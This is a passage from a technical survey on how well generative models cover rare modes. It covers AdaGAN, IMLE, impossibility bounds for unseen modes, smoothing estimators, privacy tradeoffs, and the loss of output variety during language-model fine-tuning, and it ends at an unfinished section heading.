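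AdaGAN did well on common modes. Tolstikhin and colleagues tested it on mixtures of ten Gaussians in the plane and measured coverage as the share of the data lying in the region that holds the densest 95% of the model's output. Median coverage over 35 runs was 0.59 for a single GAN, 0.71 for the best of ten GANs, 0.89 for an equal mixture of ten independent GANs and 1.00 for AdaGAN with ten GANs. They reported no coverage score for images, but found that the reweighting favored digits with unusual strokes, such as thin ones.

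Other boosting methods multiply densities instead of averaging them. *Boosted Density Estimation Remastered* (2018) needs only a classical weak learner, one that does slightly better than chance, and it captured modes faster than AdaGAN in the early rounds. However, sampling from a product of densities is hard, and the paper leaves open how to do it in higher dimensions. *Fair Densities via Boosting the Sufficient Statistics of Exponential Families* (2020) builds density estimates in a similar way and tunes the weight of each step to guarantee a level of representation, but only for sensitive groups named in advance.

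### Experiments with rare modes

Zhong and colleagues' simplest test has a large mode shaped like an expanding sine wave and a small Gaussian mode beside it, with 400 times as many points in the large one. Expectation–maximization, a GAN, a VAE and AdaGAN all missed the small mode, but the doubling algorithm found it. The average log-likelihood of small-mode points was −1.28 under the doubling algorithm's mixture and −967.64 under AdaGAN's.

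In response to a reviewer, they also computed the coverage metric from the AdaGAN paper on these data. AdaGAN scored higher overall, at 0.931 against 0.872 for their mixture, even though it scored 0 on the small mode and their mixture scored 1.

A harder test used a 21 by 21 grid of Gaussian modes plus one isolated mode at (100, 100). AdaGAN never covered the isolated mode, while the doubling algorithm covered every mode. On 20 modes along a spiral, AdaGAN covered 14. In the running-time comparison, AdaGAN took 437 minutes to train 25 generators and still missed modes, while the doubling algorithm took 134 minutes to train nine. The threshold for coverage was lenient, since a mode counted as covered if it received 1% of the samples it would get under an equal split. On easier data, ten Gaussians and Stacked MNIST, both methods covered all the modes in the same number of rounds.

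The main image experiment used the mixture of clothing images and 100 handwritten "1"s. AdaGAN and the doubling algorithm each used 30 generators, and the single GAN had about as many parameters as 30 generators combined. A perfect generator would produce about 1,500 "1"s in 900,000 images.

| Model | Images classified as "1" | Share of the expected number | Average confidence of the classifier |
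|---|---|---|---|
| Single GAN (DCGAN) | 13 | 0.9% | 0.49 |
| AdaGAN | 60 | 4% | 0.45 |
| Doubling algorithm | 289 | 19% | 0.68 |

MGAN, which trains several generators at the same time, collapsed. The images that the classifier accepted as "1"s did not look like "1"s when they came from AdaGAN or the single GAN, but many from the doubling algorithm did. The 19% result is well above the 2.6% that the theorem would guarantee if γ were 0.1, but it describes the mode as a whole, and particular kinds of "1" may be covered less well.

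During training, the "1"s' share of the total weight rose from 0.17% to a peak of about 0.5%. Zhong and colleagues guessed that a single GAN can learn the mode at about that share. They trained one on data with 300 "1"s, and 0.042% of its samples were "1"s, about a twelfth of the digit's share in the data.

The reviewers disagreed about the strength of this evidence. One wanted results on larger natural images, such as CIFAR-10 and the face collection CelebA, and still leaned toward rejection after the reply because there were none. The same reviewer had asked whether such a small mode would count as noise in practice, and the authors answered that data are often rare because they are hard to collect. Another reviewer found the classifier-based scores somewhat ad hoc and asked for precision and recall, but kept a score of 7 for the theory.

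Schreurs, Fanuel and colleagues independently tested the algorithm, which they called MwuGAN, with 15 generators in *Leverage Score Sampling for Complete Mode Coverage in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021). On a ring of eight Gaussians, four of them 20 times rarer than the others, it covered 7.9 modes on average, compared with 5.0 for a single GAN. On a grid of 25 with ten rare modes, it covered only 15.2. A mode needed 50 of 10,000 samples to count as covered, and a generator with the true proportions would put only about 32 in each rare mode, so it would also score about 15. Schreurs and colleagues wanted output spread evenly over the modes, which is a different goal from keeping a fraction of each mode's true share.

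Their test with the digits 0, 1 and 2 has the same feature. They made the 2s 20 times rarer than each of the other digits, so 10,000 samples in the right proportions would include about 244 of them. A single GAN produced 129 and MwuGAN produced 176, or 72% of the true share. Schreurs and colleagues then changed the starting weights to favor unusual examples, using ridge leverage scores, which measure how poorly the other examples can account for a given one. This raised the count to 870, more than three times the true share.

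### Pulling a sample toward every training point

*Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Li and Malik, 2018) describes a method, IMLE, that tries to reach every training example with a single generator. IMLE matches each real example to a generated sample, whereas GAN training in effect matches each generated sample to some real example.

1. Draw m samples from the generator, with m at least as large as the number of training examples.
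2. For each training example, find the nearest sample.
3. Change the generator's weights to bring each matched sample closer to its example, then draw new samples and repeat.

The loss is the average squared distance from a training example to its nearest generated sample. The method uses no discriminator, and a training example with no sample near it produces a large gradient. Li and Malik prove that minimizing the loss gives the maximum-likelihood generator, under several conditions on the family of generators, if the maximum-likelihood density is the same at all training examples. Otherwise the equivalence requires a separate weight for each example, and these weights are unknown in practice. NIPS 2018 rejected the paper, and Li and Malik posted it with the reviews.

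What IMLE does to the shares of the modes follows from a short calculation. With many samples, the expected squared distance from x to the nearest one is proportional to (m·g(x))^(−2/D), where D is the dimension of the data. For an unrestricted generator and unlimited data, the average of this over P is smallest when

g(x) ∝ p(x)^(D/(D+2))

This distribution is flatter than P, so rare modes get more than their share of the output. If two modes of equal size hold 99% and 1% of the data, the rare one gets about 9% of the output in two dimensions and 1.5% in twenty. The common mode keeps at least 0.9 of its share in both cases, so ψ is high. IMLE therefore has the opposite bias to a GAN, at least in this ideal limit.

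A limited generator gets no such guarantee, because the loss is still an average. Leaving out the "1"s, at the squared distance of 50 assumed earlier, would raise the loss by only about 0.08. Papers on IMLE tend to make stronger claims. Li and Malik write that their method operates at full recall, and *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) states that every real image is guaranteed a nearby generated one by construction. That is true when the loss is close to zero. Even then, a training example can have just one nearby sample among hundreds of thousands, so we can infer little about how often the generator produces images like it.

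Vashist and Li (2026) estimate in *ROMS-IMLE* that the original method had a recall of only 0.46 on Oxford Flowers, a collection of roughly 1,000 photographs. Adding a loss at every resolution inside the network raised it to 0.72. On CIFAR-10, their full method reached a recall of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the best of the other models they list. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, it had an FID of 2.56 with a single pass through the network, but its recall was 0.50, below the 0.59 of the diffusion-type model SiT-XL/2.

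Vashist and Li also found a weakness in the matching step. Because the samples are random, a round may contain none from a mode that the generator does cover, and the examples in that mode then get bad matches. Suppose a generator gives the neighborhood of each of n examples a probability of 1/n. If each round draws five samples per example, as theirs did, about 0.7% of the examples have no sample nearby in any given round. With two samples per example, the figure is 13.5%. To keep these bad matches from dominating, they replaced squared distance with a robust loss that largely ignores very distant matches.

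The distance alone does not distinguish an unlucky draw from a mode the generator lacks, so the robust loss also weakens the pull toward missing modes. In the experiment, recall stayed about the same, at 0.73, and FID improved from 31 to 14. But this recall covers the whole collection, so losing a rare mode would barely change it.

IMLE has spread to problems where a model must produce several different answers. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Real-time Generative Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses it to plan trajectories, and *WIMLE* (2026) uses it to predict how an environment will respond to the actions of a robot or other agent. *Inclusive GAN* (2020) adds the matching to GAN training so that minority groups in the data also have samples matched to them.

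### Other routes to a pointwise bound

*Sample-Efficient Optimization over Generative Priors via Coarse Learnability* (2025) proves a coverage condition at every point for a single generator. In one case, the generator is a Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood to data from a mixture of Gaussians. If the modes are far enough apart that the variance of the data is at least 2, the fitted Gaussian covers the whole space with high probability, and the number of examples needed grows with the fourth power of the spread of the modes. The Gaussian covers the space by stretching across the modes, as N(0, 11) did over the three-mode data. The paper proves a similar result for kernel density estimates, which place a bump on every example, if the bumps are deliberately too wide.

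*Entropy-Controlled Flow Matching* adds a pointwise version of its mode theorem. If the starting noise and the final distribution both have a density of at least some positive constant on a compact core inside each mode, then the density along the path between them also stays above a positive constant there. Like the theorem about whole modes, this version assumes that the final distribution covers the modes.

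*Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Model Averaging for Conditional Generative Models* (2026) describes a shift from GANs with several generators to methods that combine already trained models. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) treats this combination as a game in which a gating function determines how to use the expert models and an opponent picks the worst mixture of data sources. The guarantee improves greatly if the designer can assume that one source never exceeds 5% of the data, because the gating function can then largely ignore that source. In Zhong and colleagues' game, by contrast, Bob may put all his weight on a single point, however rare, so Alice can't ignore any point.

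## What finite data allow and what they rule out

Zhong and colleagues prove that their mixture covers every training example, but their result for unseen data excludes a small share of P, and that share may contain a rare mode. People who use a generator usually want it to cover all of P, including kinds of data missing from the training sample. The proof leaves open whether a better method could guarantee that.

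A training procedure takes n examples and returns a generator G. It guarantees coverage over a class of distributions if, for every P in the class, with high probability over the draw of the examples, g(x) ≥ ψ·p(x) at every x. The class has to be stated because P is not known in advance. If the class contains every distribution, no procedure can guarantee coverage for any positive ψ.

### A mode with no examples

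Choose an ordinary data distribution P₀ and K separate places that P₀ never reaches. For each place j, define a distribution that behaves like P₀ except for a mode of weight 1/n in that place:

P_j = (1 − 1/n)·P₀ + (1/n)·H_j

where H_j is any distribution inside place j. A training method then receives n examples from one of these K distributions.

1. All n examples miss the mode with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 0.37.
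2. When they do, they are ordinary draws from P₀ and contain no information about j. The method therefore returns the same generators, equally often, wherever the mode lies.
3. A generator's probabilities add up to 1, so it gives the K places at most 1/K each on average. For at least one j, then, place j receives at most 1/K of the output, averaged over the runs in which the mode left no examples.
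4. The true share of that place is 1/n, so the average ψ in those runs is at most n/K.

With n = 60,000 and K = 10⁹, the bound is 0.00006. A billion places is not many for images, since a pattern of 30 squares, each black or white, has about a billion versions. Each additional square doubles the number of versions and halves the bound.

A mode of weight 1/n has about a 37% chance of leaving no examples in a sample of size n. A distribution can contain many such modes, and with ten of them, the chance that at least one leaves no examples is about 99%.

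Forward KL is an average over P, so losing the hidden mode barely changes it. If G matches P everywhere else and gives the hidden mode a billionth of its output, forward KL is about 0.00015 nats. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2026) uses nearly the same construction to prove a lower bound on the error in forward KL. There, P either puts all its probability on one outcome or gives ln(1/δ)/n to one of the other k − 1. If n is at least k, then for every estimator, some such P makes forward KL at least ln(k)·ln(1/δ)/(14n) with probability at least δ. This lower bound shrinks as n grows, and it depends only on the logarithm of the number of places the hidden mode could be, whereas the bound on ψ shrinks in proportion to that number.

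Missing modes in real data may be easier to guess than those in the argument. For example, a model trained only on red trucks, red cars and blue cars may produce blue trucks because its architecture favors such combinations. This is consistent with the argument, because the model covers P well only as one of the distributions that its architecture favors, and it covers other distributions worse. A good guess about where unseen data lie is a restriction on P, and every pointwise guarantee requires such a restriction.

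### How much of a restriction

Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat (2008), in *Coding on countably infinite alphabets*, work out how strong the restriction must be for a generator chosen before any data arrive. They study compression, where ln(p/g) is the excess length of a code. Let p̂(x) be the highest probability that any distribution in a class gives to x, and let S be the sum of p̂(x) over all x. The largest excess over the class can be finite exactly when S is finite.

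If g(x) ≥ ψ·p(x) for every member of the class, then g(x) ≥ ψ·p̂(x), and summing over x gives 1 ≥ ψ·S. Conversely, the generator g(x) = p̂(x)/S has a ψ of at least 1/S against every member, so the best constant for the class is exactly 1/S.

For the hidden-mode distributions together with P₀, S is 1 + K/n, so the best constant without data is n/(n + K). With the numbers above, this is again 0.00006. The 60,000 examples therefore barely help in finding the mode if none of them comes from it.

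A loose restriction can also guarantee a positive ψ. Suppose the outcomes are the positive integers and we know only that p(x) ≤ 10/x². Then S is about 5.8, and a single generator, chosen before seeing any data, has a ψ of at least 0.17 against every such distribution. If we know only that p(x) ≤ 10/x, S is infinite and no positive constant can be guaranteed.

Boucheron and colleagues also describe a class on which forward KL can be bounded even though pointwise coverage can't be guaranteed. Its k-th member gives probability f(k) to outcome k and the rest to outcome 0. Let f(k) = 1/ln(k + 2). A generator that gives half its output to outcome 0 and spreads the other half over the remaining outcomes in proportion to 1/k² keeps forward KL below 3 nats against every member. But the values f(k) add up to infinity, so ψ is 0 for the class.

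Data help by shrinking the class of candidate distributions. If the examples yield a set that contains P with probability 1 − δ, applying the same recipe to that set gives ψ ≥ 1/S with the same probability, where S is now computed over the smaller set.

### A finite list of outcomes

Suppose P has k possible outcomes, all known in advance. Outcome j has probability p_j and appears N_j times among n examples. The aim is to find an upper limit for each p_j such that all k limits hold at once.

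1. For any s > 0 and a > 0, the exponential form of Markov's inequality bounds the chance that outcome j is much more common than its count suggests:

   Pr(n·p_j ≥ 2N_j + a) ≤ exp( s(n·p_j − a)/2 − n·p_j·(1 − e^(−s)) )

2. At s ≈ 1.594, s/2 equals 1 − e^(−s). The terms with n·p_j cancel, which leaves exp(−0.797a) whatever p_j is.
3. With a = 1.26·ln(k/δ), that chance is at most δ/k. Adding up over the k outcomes, n·p_j ≤ 2N_j + a holds for all of them with probability at least 1 − δ.
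4. Make the generator proportional to these upper limits. With λ = a/2 = 0.63·ln(k/δ), this means adding λ to every count:

   g_j = (N_j + λ) / (n + λk)

   and ψ ≥ 1 / (2·(1 + λk/n)).

Once the number of examples n reaches λk, which is of order k·log k, ψ is at least ¼. Stacked MNIST has k = 1,000 digit combinations, so with δ = 0.01, λ is 7.3. In that case, 7,300 examples guarantee a ψ of at least ¼, and 128,000 examples guarantee at least 0.47.

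No method can succeed with much less data. Suppose one common outcome has half the probability, and the rest is split equally among n/ln k others, chosen at random. Each of these has probability ln(k)/(2n), and the sample misses it with probability of about 1/√k. If n lies between k and ½·k·ln k, the sample misses many of them. Because they were chosen at random, the sample gives no way to distinguish them from the other unseen outcomes, and there are at least about k/2 unseen outcomes in total. The generator can give these an average probability of at most about 2/k each, so ψ is at most about 4n/(k·ln k).

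**Laplace smoothing** adds 1 to every count instead of λ. Its expected forward KL is at most ln(1 + (k − 1)/(n + 1)), which is less than k/n, for every P. For the digit combinations with 128,000 examples, this bound is 0.008 nats. Coverage at the worst point can still be poor. If 999 outcomes each have probability 5/n, with n much larger than 1,000, the sample misses about seven of them, and the smoothed generator gives each missing one about 1/n, a fifth of its true share. Adding 7.3 instead of 1 fixes this but can increase forward KL. With 128,000 examples, forward KL rises from 0.008 to 0.055 nats if P puts all its probability on one outcome.

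Mourtada determines how well any rule of this kind can do in forward KL with high probability. For Laplace smoothing, the error exceeds a constant times

(k + ln(1/δ)·ln ln(1/δ)) / n

with probability at most 4δ. Every estimator that is near-optimal at ordinary confidence levels incurs the double logarithm as well. Adding max(1, ln(1/δ)/k) to each count replaces ln ln(1/δ) with ln k, which is smaller when δ is extremely small, and a matching lower bound shows that no estimator does better by more than a constant factor. The upper bounds have a constant of 110,000, so they describe how the error grows and give no useful figure for a sample of this size. For coverage, the telling detail is the amount of smoothing. Adding 1 is enough for forward KL until δ falls below e^(−k), while a constant ψ needs an amount that grows with ln k at every confidence level.

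### The missing mass

The missing mass is the total probability of the outcomes that never appear in the sample. Its expected value is Σ p_j(1 − p_j)ⁿ, where p_j is the probability of outcome j and n is the sample size. Each term is at most 1/(e·n), so with k outcomes the expected missing mass is at most k/(e·n). For the digit combinations, this bound is 0.3%.

A sample can give a good estimate of its missing mass, the total probability of outcomes that don't appear in it, but it doesn't show where that mass lies. The Good–Turing estimate, which dates to I. J. Good's work in 1953, is the share of examples whose outcome appears exactly once. Its expected value equals the expected missing mass of a sample one example smaller. If 5% of the examples have outcomes that appear only once, about 5% of the next batch will probably have outcomes not seen in the sample.

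The estimate is good only in absolute terms. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator keeps the relative error small for every distribution. For any estimator, there are arbitrarily large sample sizes at which some distribution makes the relative error exceed a fixed threshold with more than a fixed probability. The proof uses 0.0001 for both the threshold and the probability, without optimizing either value.

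The missing mass shrinks at a rate that depends on the tail of P. If the probability of outcome j falls like 1/j², the missing mass is about 0.69/√n, or 0.28% after 60,000 examples. If it falls geometrically, the missing mass is of order 1/n. In Mourtada's analysis, the missing mass is roughly the number of outcomes with probability near 1/n, divided by n. He also bounds a larger quantity, the total probability of the outcomes whose sample frequency is at most a quarter of their probability. For a generator that copies the training sample, this quantity is exactly the share of the data on which g/p is at most ¼.

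### Infinitely many outcomes

Adding λ to every count is impossible when there are infinitely many outcomes, because the added counts would sum to infinity. *There is no Universal Source Code for an Infinite Source Alphabet* (Györfi, Páli and van der Meulen, 1994) proves that no other method can guarantee a finite forward KL in this case. For any sequence of estimators, there is a distribution P on the positive integers, with finite entropy, for which forward KL is infinite at every sample size with probability 1.

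Their construction divides the integers into blocks, where block k contains the 2^k integers from 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1. P gives each block a known probability q_k and puts all of it on a single member c_k that the estimator does not know.

1. After n examples, at most n blocks have produced any data. In all the others, c_k could be any member.
2. The estimator can at best spread a block's probability over its 2^k members. At least half of the members then receive less than 2/2^k of it.
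3. If c_k is random, it falls among those members at least half the time, and the block then adds about q_k·(k − 1)·ln 2 to forward KL.
4. The proof chooses q_k so that the entropy is finite but Σ k·q_k is infinite, as it is for q_k proportional to 1/k². The additions therefore never stop growing. Since this happens for a random choice of the c_k, it happens for some fixed choice.

Forward KL is therefore infinite at every n, and since it is at most ln(1/ψ), ψ is also 0 at every n. This is worse than the hidden-mode result, where P changed with n and the failure had a probability of 0.37, because here the estimator fails with certainty at every sample size on a single fixed P.

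Györfi and colleagues call their example mainly of theoretical interest, because its average of log X is infinite and typical sources have a finite one. That limits its relevance to forward KL but not to ψ. If q_k is proportional to 1/k³ instead, the average of log X is finite and forward KL can shrink to zero, but the coverage constant is still 0 at every sample size. In each unseen block, half the members receive less than 2/2^k, and c_k is among them in infinitely many blocks. If block 30 is one of these, g/p at c_30 is below about 0.00006, and the ratio goes to 0 along these blocks as k grows.

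### A known reference distribution

Barron, Györfi and van der Meulen found in 1992 that a distribution P can be estimated in forward KL when there is a known distribution M with KL(P||M) finite. Morvai, Yakowitz and Algoet (1997) discuss this result alongside the impossibility result for infinite alphabets in *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series*, and Silva (2017) describes the estimator in *Shannon Entropy Estimation in ∞-Alphabets from Convergence Results*.

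1. Divide the space into as many cells as possible, each with a probability of at least h under M.
2. Estimate the probability of each cell by the share of the examples that fall in it, and spread it within the cell in the same proportions as M.
3. Mix the result with M itself, giving M the weight a.

Forward KL goes to zero with probability 1 if a and h both shrink to zero as n grows, slowly enough that n·a·h stays at least about 1. Dębowski (2022), in *Universal Densities Exist for Every Finite Reference Measure*, proves a related result for sequences of dependent data. He concludes that a finite alphabet is not essential, and he attributes the failure on the integers to their lack of a uniform distribution.

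Pointwise coverage places a stricter condition on the reference M, that p/m be bounded. The estimate's density at x is at most about m(x)/h, so if p/m is unbounded, g/p gets arbitrarily close to 0 somewhere, and ψ is 0 at every n even as forward KL vanishes. If p/m never exceeds some B, M alone has ψ ≥ 1/B. Holding M's weight a at ½ instead of letting it shrink guarantees ψ ≥ 1/(2B) whatever the data, and leaves the other half of the output free to fit the examples.

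### Continuous data

With continuous data, a hidden mode can be an arbitrarily narrow spike, so K has no limit unless something rules out such spikes. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) notes that density estimation in general requires smoothness or some other structural condition.

Suppose P lives on the unit cube in d dimensions and we have an estimate ĝ that is never more than ε from p. If p is at least c everywhere, ĝ itself has a ψ of at least 1 − ε/c. This is a strong demand, since a density of at least 0.1 throughout the cube of all possible images means that a tenth of the data are pure noise. Without it, the trick from the finite case still works. Let

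g(x) = (ĝ(x) + ε) / (1 + ε)

Since ĝ(x) + ε ≥ p(x), ψ is at least 1/(1 + ε).

The remaining question is how small ε can be. The standard estimate places a bump of width h on every example. It has a bias of order h^β, where β measures smoothness (β = 2 roughly means a bounded second derivative), and a random error of order √(ln n/(n·h^d)). Balancing the two gives the best possible rate for the largest error:

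ε ≈ C · (ln n / n)^(β/(2β + d))

*A model-based approach to density estimation in sup-norm* (Maillard, 2025) gives an estimator that reaches this rate without needing the smoothness in advance. The table uses β = 2 and omits the constant C, which is larger when the class allows rougher densities.

| Dimension d | ε/C at n = 60,000 | Bump width h | Examples needed for ε/C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
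| 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 9,100 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 190 million |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 10⁵⁴ |

In 100 dimensions the best bump is almost as wide as the cube, so the examples give little information about where the density is high. The hidden-mode argument leads to the same conclusion without the constant. Cutting every side of the cube in half gives 2^d boxes, and the rare mode can be a smooth bump that fills one of them. In two dimensions there are only four boxes, so the mode cannot stay hidden from 60,000 examples. The average number of examples per box, n/K, falls to 0.06 in 20 dimensions and 5 × 10⁻²⁶ in 100. *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (2017) puts the boundary for estimating the density at a dimension that grows slightly more slowly than ln n, and ln n is 11 for 60,000 examples.

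Tails are a problem even in one dimension. No constant ε can be added on the whole line, because it would integrate to infinity, and an error of ε is too large where p is far smaller than ε. *On adaptive minimax density estimation on R^d* (2012) describes an essential difference between estimating a density on the whole space and on a bounded interval. *On the estimation of smooth densities by strict probability densities* (Giné and Sang, 2010) proves that its estimators reach the optimal rate only on bounded sets where a preliminary estimate stays away from zero. A known limit on the tail, such as p(x) ≤ 10·e^(−|x|), restores a positive constant, for the same reason that the limit 10/x² did on the integers.

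Structure in the data can make up for high dimension. Maillard recovers the one-dimensional rate when the density follows a single-index model, meaning it varies along only one unknown direction. Images may have a different structure if they lie on a low-dimensional surface, but this makes pointwise coverage harder. Because G must equal ψ·P + (1 − ψ)·R, a positive ψ requires G to put at least a share ψ of its output exactly on the surface. If all of the generator's output misses the surface, even slightly, ψ is 0.

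A coarser guarantee is possible if we fix k cells before looking at the data and apply the finite result to them. With δ = 0.01, 60,000 examples guarantee that each of about 7,000 cells, and every union of them, gets at least a quarter of its true probability. The guarantee does not cover how output is distributed within a cell. To meet it, the model must put some output in cells from which it has no examples.

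### Covering a single person's record

When the rare item is one person's record, covering it can reveal that the person was in the training data. Under the standard formal definition of privacy, a training method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any set of possible results by a factor of at most e^ε.

Suppose a method promises to cover every training example, and take a record that lies in one of K places where no other record lies. A generator that covers it with constant ψ gives that place at least ψ/n of its output. Now train without the record. The resulting generator can give that much to at most n/ψ places, so for a place chosen at random the chance is at most n/(ψK). If the method keeps its promise 90% of the time, privacy requires

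0.9 ≤ e^ε · n/(ψK)

With n = 60,000, K = 10⁹ and ψ = ¼, ε must be at least 8.2, which means that one record changes the probability of some result by a factor of 3,750. At ε = 1, which is fairly strong protection, ψ can be at most 0.0002. Someone who can compute g can look up its value at the place directly, but someone who can only draw samples needs about n/ψ of them, or 240,000 when ψ = ¼, to expect one from there.

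The conflict between privacy and coverage shrinks quickly as the mode grows. Removing m records changes a private method's output probabilities by at most a factor of e^(mε), so for a mode with 100 similar records, such as the "1"s among the clothes, the same calculation requires an ε of only 0.13 per record. A private method can therefore cover a small group, though it can't reliably cover a person whose data resemble nobody else's.

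Private estimation usually aims for accuracy in a distance that changes little when one record is lost. *Instance-Optimal Private Density Estimation in the Wasserstein Distance* (2024) uses the Wasserstein distance, where dropping one of n records adds at most 1/n times the width of the space to the error. Its benchmark is an algorithm that is given the approximate probability of every point in advance. A pointwise guarantee would require estimating those probabilities from the data.

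## Language models: variety lost in fine-tuning, and the limits of covering a language

A language model has infinitely many possible outputs because a text can have any length. For an infinite set of outcomes, no method can guarantee a positive coverage constant ψ without some restriction on P. Developers usually pre-train a model by maximum likelihood on a very large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Much of the variety from pre-training disappears during post-training.

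### Positive probability for every text

To choose the next token, the network computes a score s_i for every token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

A softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step, because an exponential is never zero. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so every finite text also has a positive probability, and a softmax model never drops a mode in the strict sense.

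This formal coverage guarantees little for rare content, because small errors multiply over the length of a text. If the model gives each token of a 1,000-token document 99% of its true probability, the ratio g/p for the document is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Texts can be arbitrarily long, so ψ can be 0 even though g/p is above 0 for every text.

Whole kinds of text are covered better than single texts, because too little probability on one recipe can be offset by too much on another, but the guarantee for them is still weak. If forward KL is 0.01 nats per token, it is 10 nats for documents of 1,000 tokens. The earlier bound from forward KL then guarantees only that the model gives a kind of document with a 0.1% share of the data at least e^(−10,001) of that share.

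Common sampling settings remove even the formal coverage. At each step, top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold a share p of the probability. If 2% of stories open with words in the least likely 5% of the first token's probability, sampling with p = 0.95 never produces those stories, however well the model learned them. A temperature T below 1 makes unlikely tokens rarer by raising every token probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.6, odds of 100 to 1 become about 2,150 to 1.

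### Fine-tuning on a reward

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is maximum likelihood on selected example answers. A reward stage usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, developers fit a reward r(x) to people's judgments of answers and train the model to score highly on it. Let B be the model before this stage, with probability b(x) for answer x. Developers usually maximize the same objective as in the reward fine-tuning of diffusion models, with the weight of the penalty for leaving B now written as β. The best generator G* is therefore again the starting model reweighted by reward:

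g*(x) = b(x)·e^(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ b(x)·e^(r(x)/β)

Solving for r(x) and substituting it into the objective gives

E_G[r(x)] − β·KL(G||B) = β ln Z − β·KL(G||G*)

A KL divergence is never negative, which is why no generator does better than G*.

If all rewards lie in a range of width R, then Z is at most e^(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward. Therefore

g*(x) / b(x) ≥ e^(−R/β) at every x

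This is pointwise coverage relative to the base model. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the constant is e^(−10), or about 4.5·10⁻⁵. The worst case occurs when nearly all of the base model's answers earn the top reward and a rare kind earns the lowest. Milder differences in reward cost much less:

| β | Worst case, R = 1 | Rare kind of answer that scores 0.1 below the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
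| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | 0.14 |

As before, multiplying this constant by the base model's own ψ gives a bound for the original data.

### Why real training can do worse

The identity for the objective also implies that a missing mode lowers the objective only slightly. A generator G falls short of the optimum by β·KL(G||G*), which is a reverse KL. If G* gives some kind of answer a 1% share and G drops it, the shortfall is about 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 when β = 0.1. Training that comes within 0.001 of the optimum may therefore have lost that kind of answer completely. Reinforcement learning also updates the model from its own samples, so once the model stops producing an answer, it gets no reward for that answer that could bring it back.

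Many pipelines don't use this objective. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, note that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models, has no KL penalty. Without one, the optimal model gives only the highest-scoring answers. Another common method, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Karouzos and colleagues cite findings that its gradients disproportionately suppress the rejected answers and that it can shift probability to unintended answers.

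The reward itself may favor common text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers prefer familiar wording, and they model the reward as

r(x) = r_true(x) + α·ln b(x)

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Substituting this into the formula for G* gives

g*(x) ∝ b(x)^γ · e^(r_true(x)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

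Any positive α makes the model favor common answers more than the base model did. Suppose five answers are equally good and the base model gives them 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. With γ = 2, the shares of the most and least common answers become 77% and 0.8%. With γ = 5, they become 98.7% and 0.001%. The bound e^(−R/β) falls to zero, because ln b(x) has no lower limit and R is therefore infinite.

To test for such a preference, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The fitted α was 0.57 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. The fit used log-likelihood per token, but the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so these values support the direction of the effect but can't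 be put directly into the formula to estimate its size.

### How much variety fine-tuning removes

The makers of Olmo 3 publish a version of the model from each training stage, so Karouzos and colleagues could find which stages reduced variety. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt. Their main measure of variety was the average distance in meaning between answers, computed from numerical representations of the text. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

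| Training path | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think: reasoning traces from two teacher models | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct: data from a wider set of sources | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning directly on the base model | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The stage without a KL penalty reduced variety least on average, although in the Instruct path it removed 37% of the base model's variety on school mathematics problems. The biggest loss came from fitting the model to the output of two teachers. Maximum likelihood should have this effect when the new examples cover less than the old ones. The two main paths are not independent, because the Instruct model started from the Think model after SFT.

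Some of the variety lost in fine-tuning consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on short programming problems. On story writing, the effective number of distinct stories among 16 samples per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the fine-tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Sixteen samples are too few to show much about rare answers, since an answer with a 1% share would appear in only about 15% of such batches.

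Measuring coverage directly requires a known target distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, stated the target in the prompt and asked the model for one draw per call. When told to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

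Jang and colleagues also measured the total variation between the requested and actual frequencies over five targets. For three families of open models, the average rose from about 0.2 in the base model to between 0.34 and 0.54 after instruction tuning. In OLMo-2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, it grew at every stage:

| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average total variation |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
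| After SFT | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

More training alone does not explain the effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pre-training on further text without instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203 (lower is better), while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540. Raising the temperature is not a practical fix. For some targets the top two scores differed by more than 14 nats. Recovering a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

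### Asking for several answers at once

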